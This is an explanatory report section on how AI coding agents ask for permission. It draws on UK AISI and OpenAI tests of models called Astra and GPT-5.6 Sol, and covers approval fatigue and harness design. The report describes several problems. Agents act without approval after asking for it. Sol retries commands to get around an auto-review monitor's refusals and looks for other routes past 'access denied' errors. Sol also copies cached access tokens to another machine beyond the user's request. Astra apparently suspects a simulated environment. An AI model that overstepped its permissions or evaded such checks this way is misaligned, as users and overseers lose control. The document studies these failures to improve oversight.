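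When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs. Setting a clear limit at the start therefore prevented far more attacks than leaving the model to ask. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this influenced the model's actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence about real use.

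When an agent asks for permission and then acts without it, the harness may be part of the cause. Unattended agents often receive automatic messages telling them to continue, and a model that has just asked for permission can treat such a message as approval. A harness can prevent this by blocking the action until a person approves it, whatever other text the model receives.

Agents also have to accept a refusal. Codex's Auto-review setting uses a second model to judge certain commands that would run outside the agent's permitted area and block unsafe ones. In tests that began just after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning from the environment, such as an "access denied" error, Sol looked for another way through in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were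 low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards.

### Too many prompts and too few

The *Model Spec* warns that repeatedly asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to approve every request automatically, a problem often called approval fatigue. Anthropic similarly argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

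Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. At one permission prompt every two minutes, they would make 600 decisions a week. The rise in automatic approval from 20% to 40% of sessions could reflect growing trust, as Anthropic suggests, but it could also come from tired users who had stopped reading the prompts and switched them off. To separate these explanations, researchers could plant an obviously wrong request among ordinary ones and see whether users catch it less often after a long run of prompts.

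Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. If it asks permission for all 1,000 and the user reads one prompt in twenty carefully, the user catches 0.5 harmful actions on average. If it asks only about the 50 riskiest, which include 8 of the harmful ones, and the user reads three in four carefully, the user catches 6 on average. Two harmful actions then go ahead without review, but the user still catches more on average as long as they read carefully more than 1.25 times as often as when asked about everything.

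Asking permission too rarely also causes problems. At Astra's rate in the simulation, an organisation that gave it 10,000 coding tasks a week would see about six actions a week that users would strongly object to. This estimate is rough because the tasks came from OpenAI's staff and the simulation covered one turn of each.

Few tool calls look irreversible, so asking only about those would sharply reduce permission prompts. This rule would have caught the deletion of the wrong virtual machines, but not the helper with its approvals switched off, because that setting is reversible. A sensible rule would therefore also cover new permissions, the use of credentials, and changes to approval settings.

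The wording of a permission request matters too. A user who has just authorised a deletion may click "allow" on a bare request to run a delete command without noticing that the targets have changed. A clearer request would be "I couldn't find machines 1 to 3. Shall I delete 5 to 7 instead?"

A second model can take over some of the reviewing. In a test of computer use that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unsafe outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%, and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%. It doesn't need the user's attention, but it can only judge whether a command looks safe, so it can't tell the agent which of two meetings the user meant.

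For some steps, it is better for the user to take over than to give the agent permission. Missing credentials or access caused 12% of Claude's stops. If the user logs in and then hands back the session, the agent can continue without holding the password. In another flagged case, GPT-5.6 Sol instead found cached access tokens, copied them to a different machine and restarted a job with them, although the user had asked only that the job keep running.

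Taking over a half-finished job is harder, because the person has to know what state it is in. The *Model Spec* tells agents that, before any irreversible step, they should prepare for a sudden stop by backing up the data, trying a dry run, and recording what they have done and how to reverse it. With that record, someone taking over the transfer of 10,000 orders can see which are already in the new database and continue from there.
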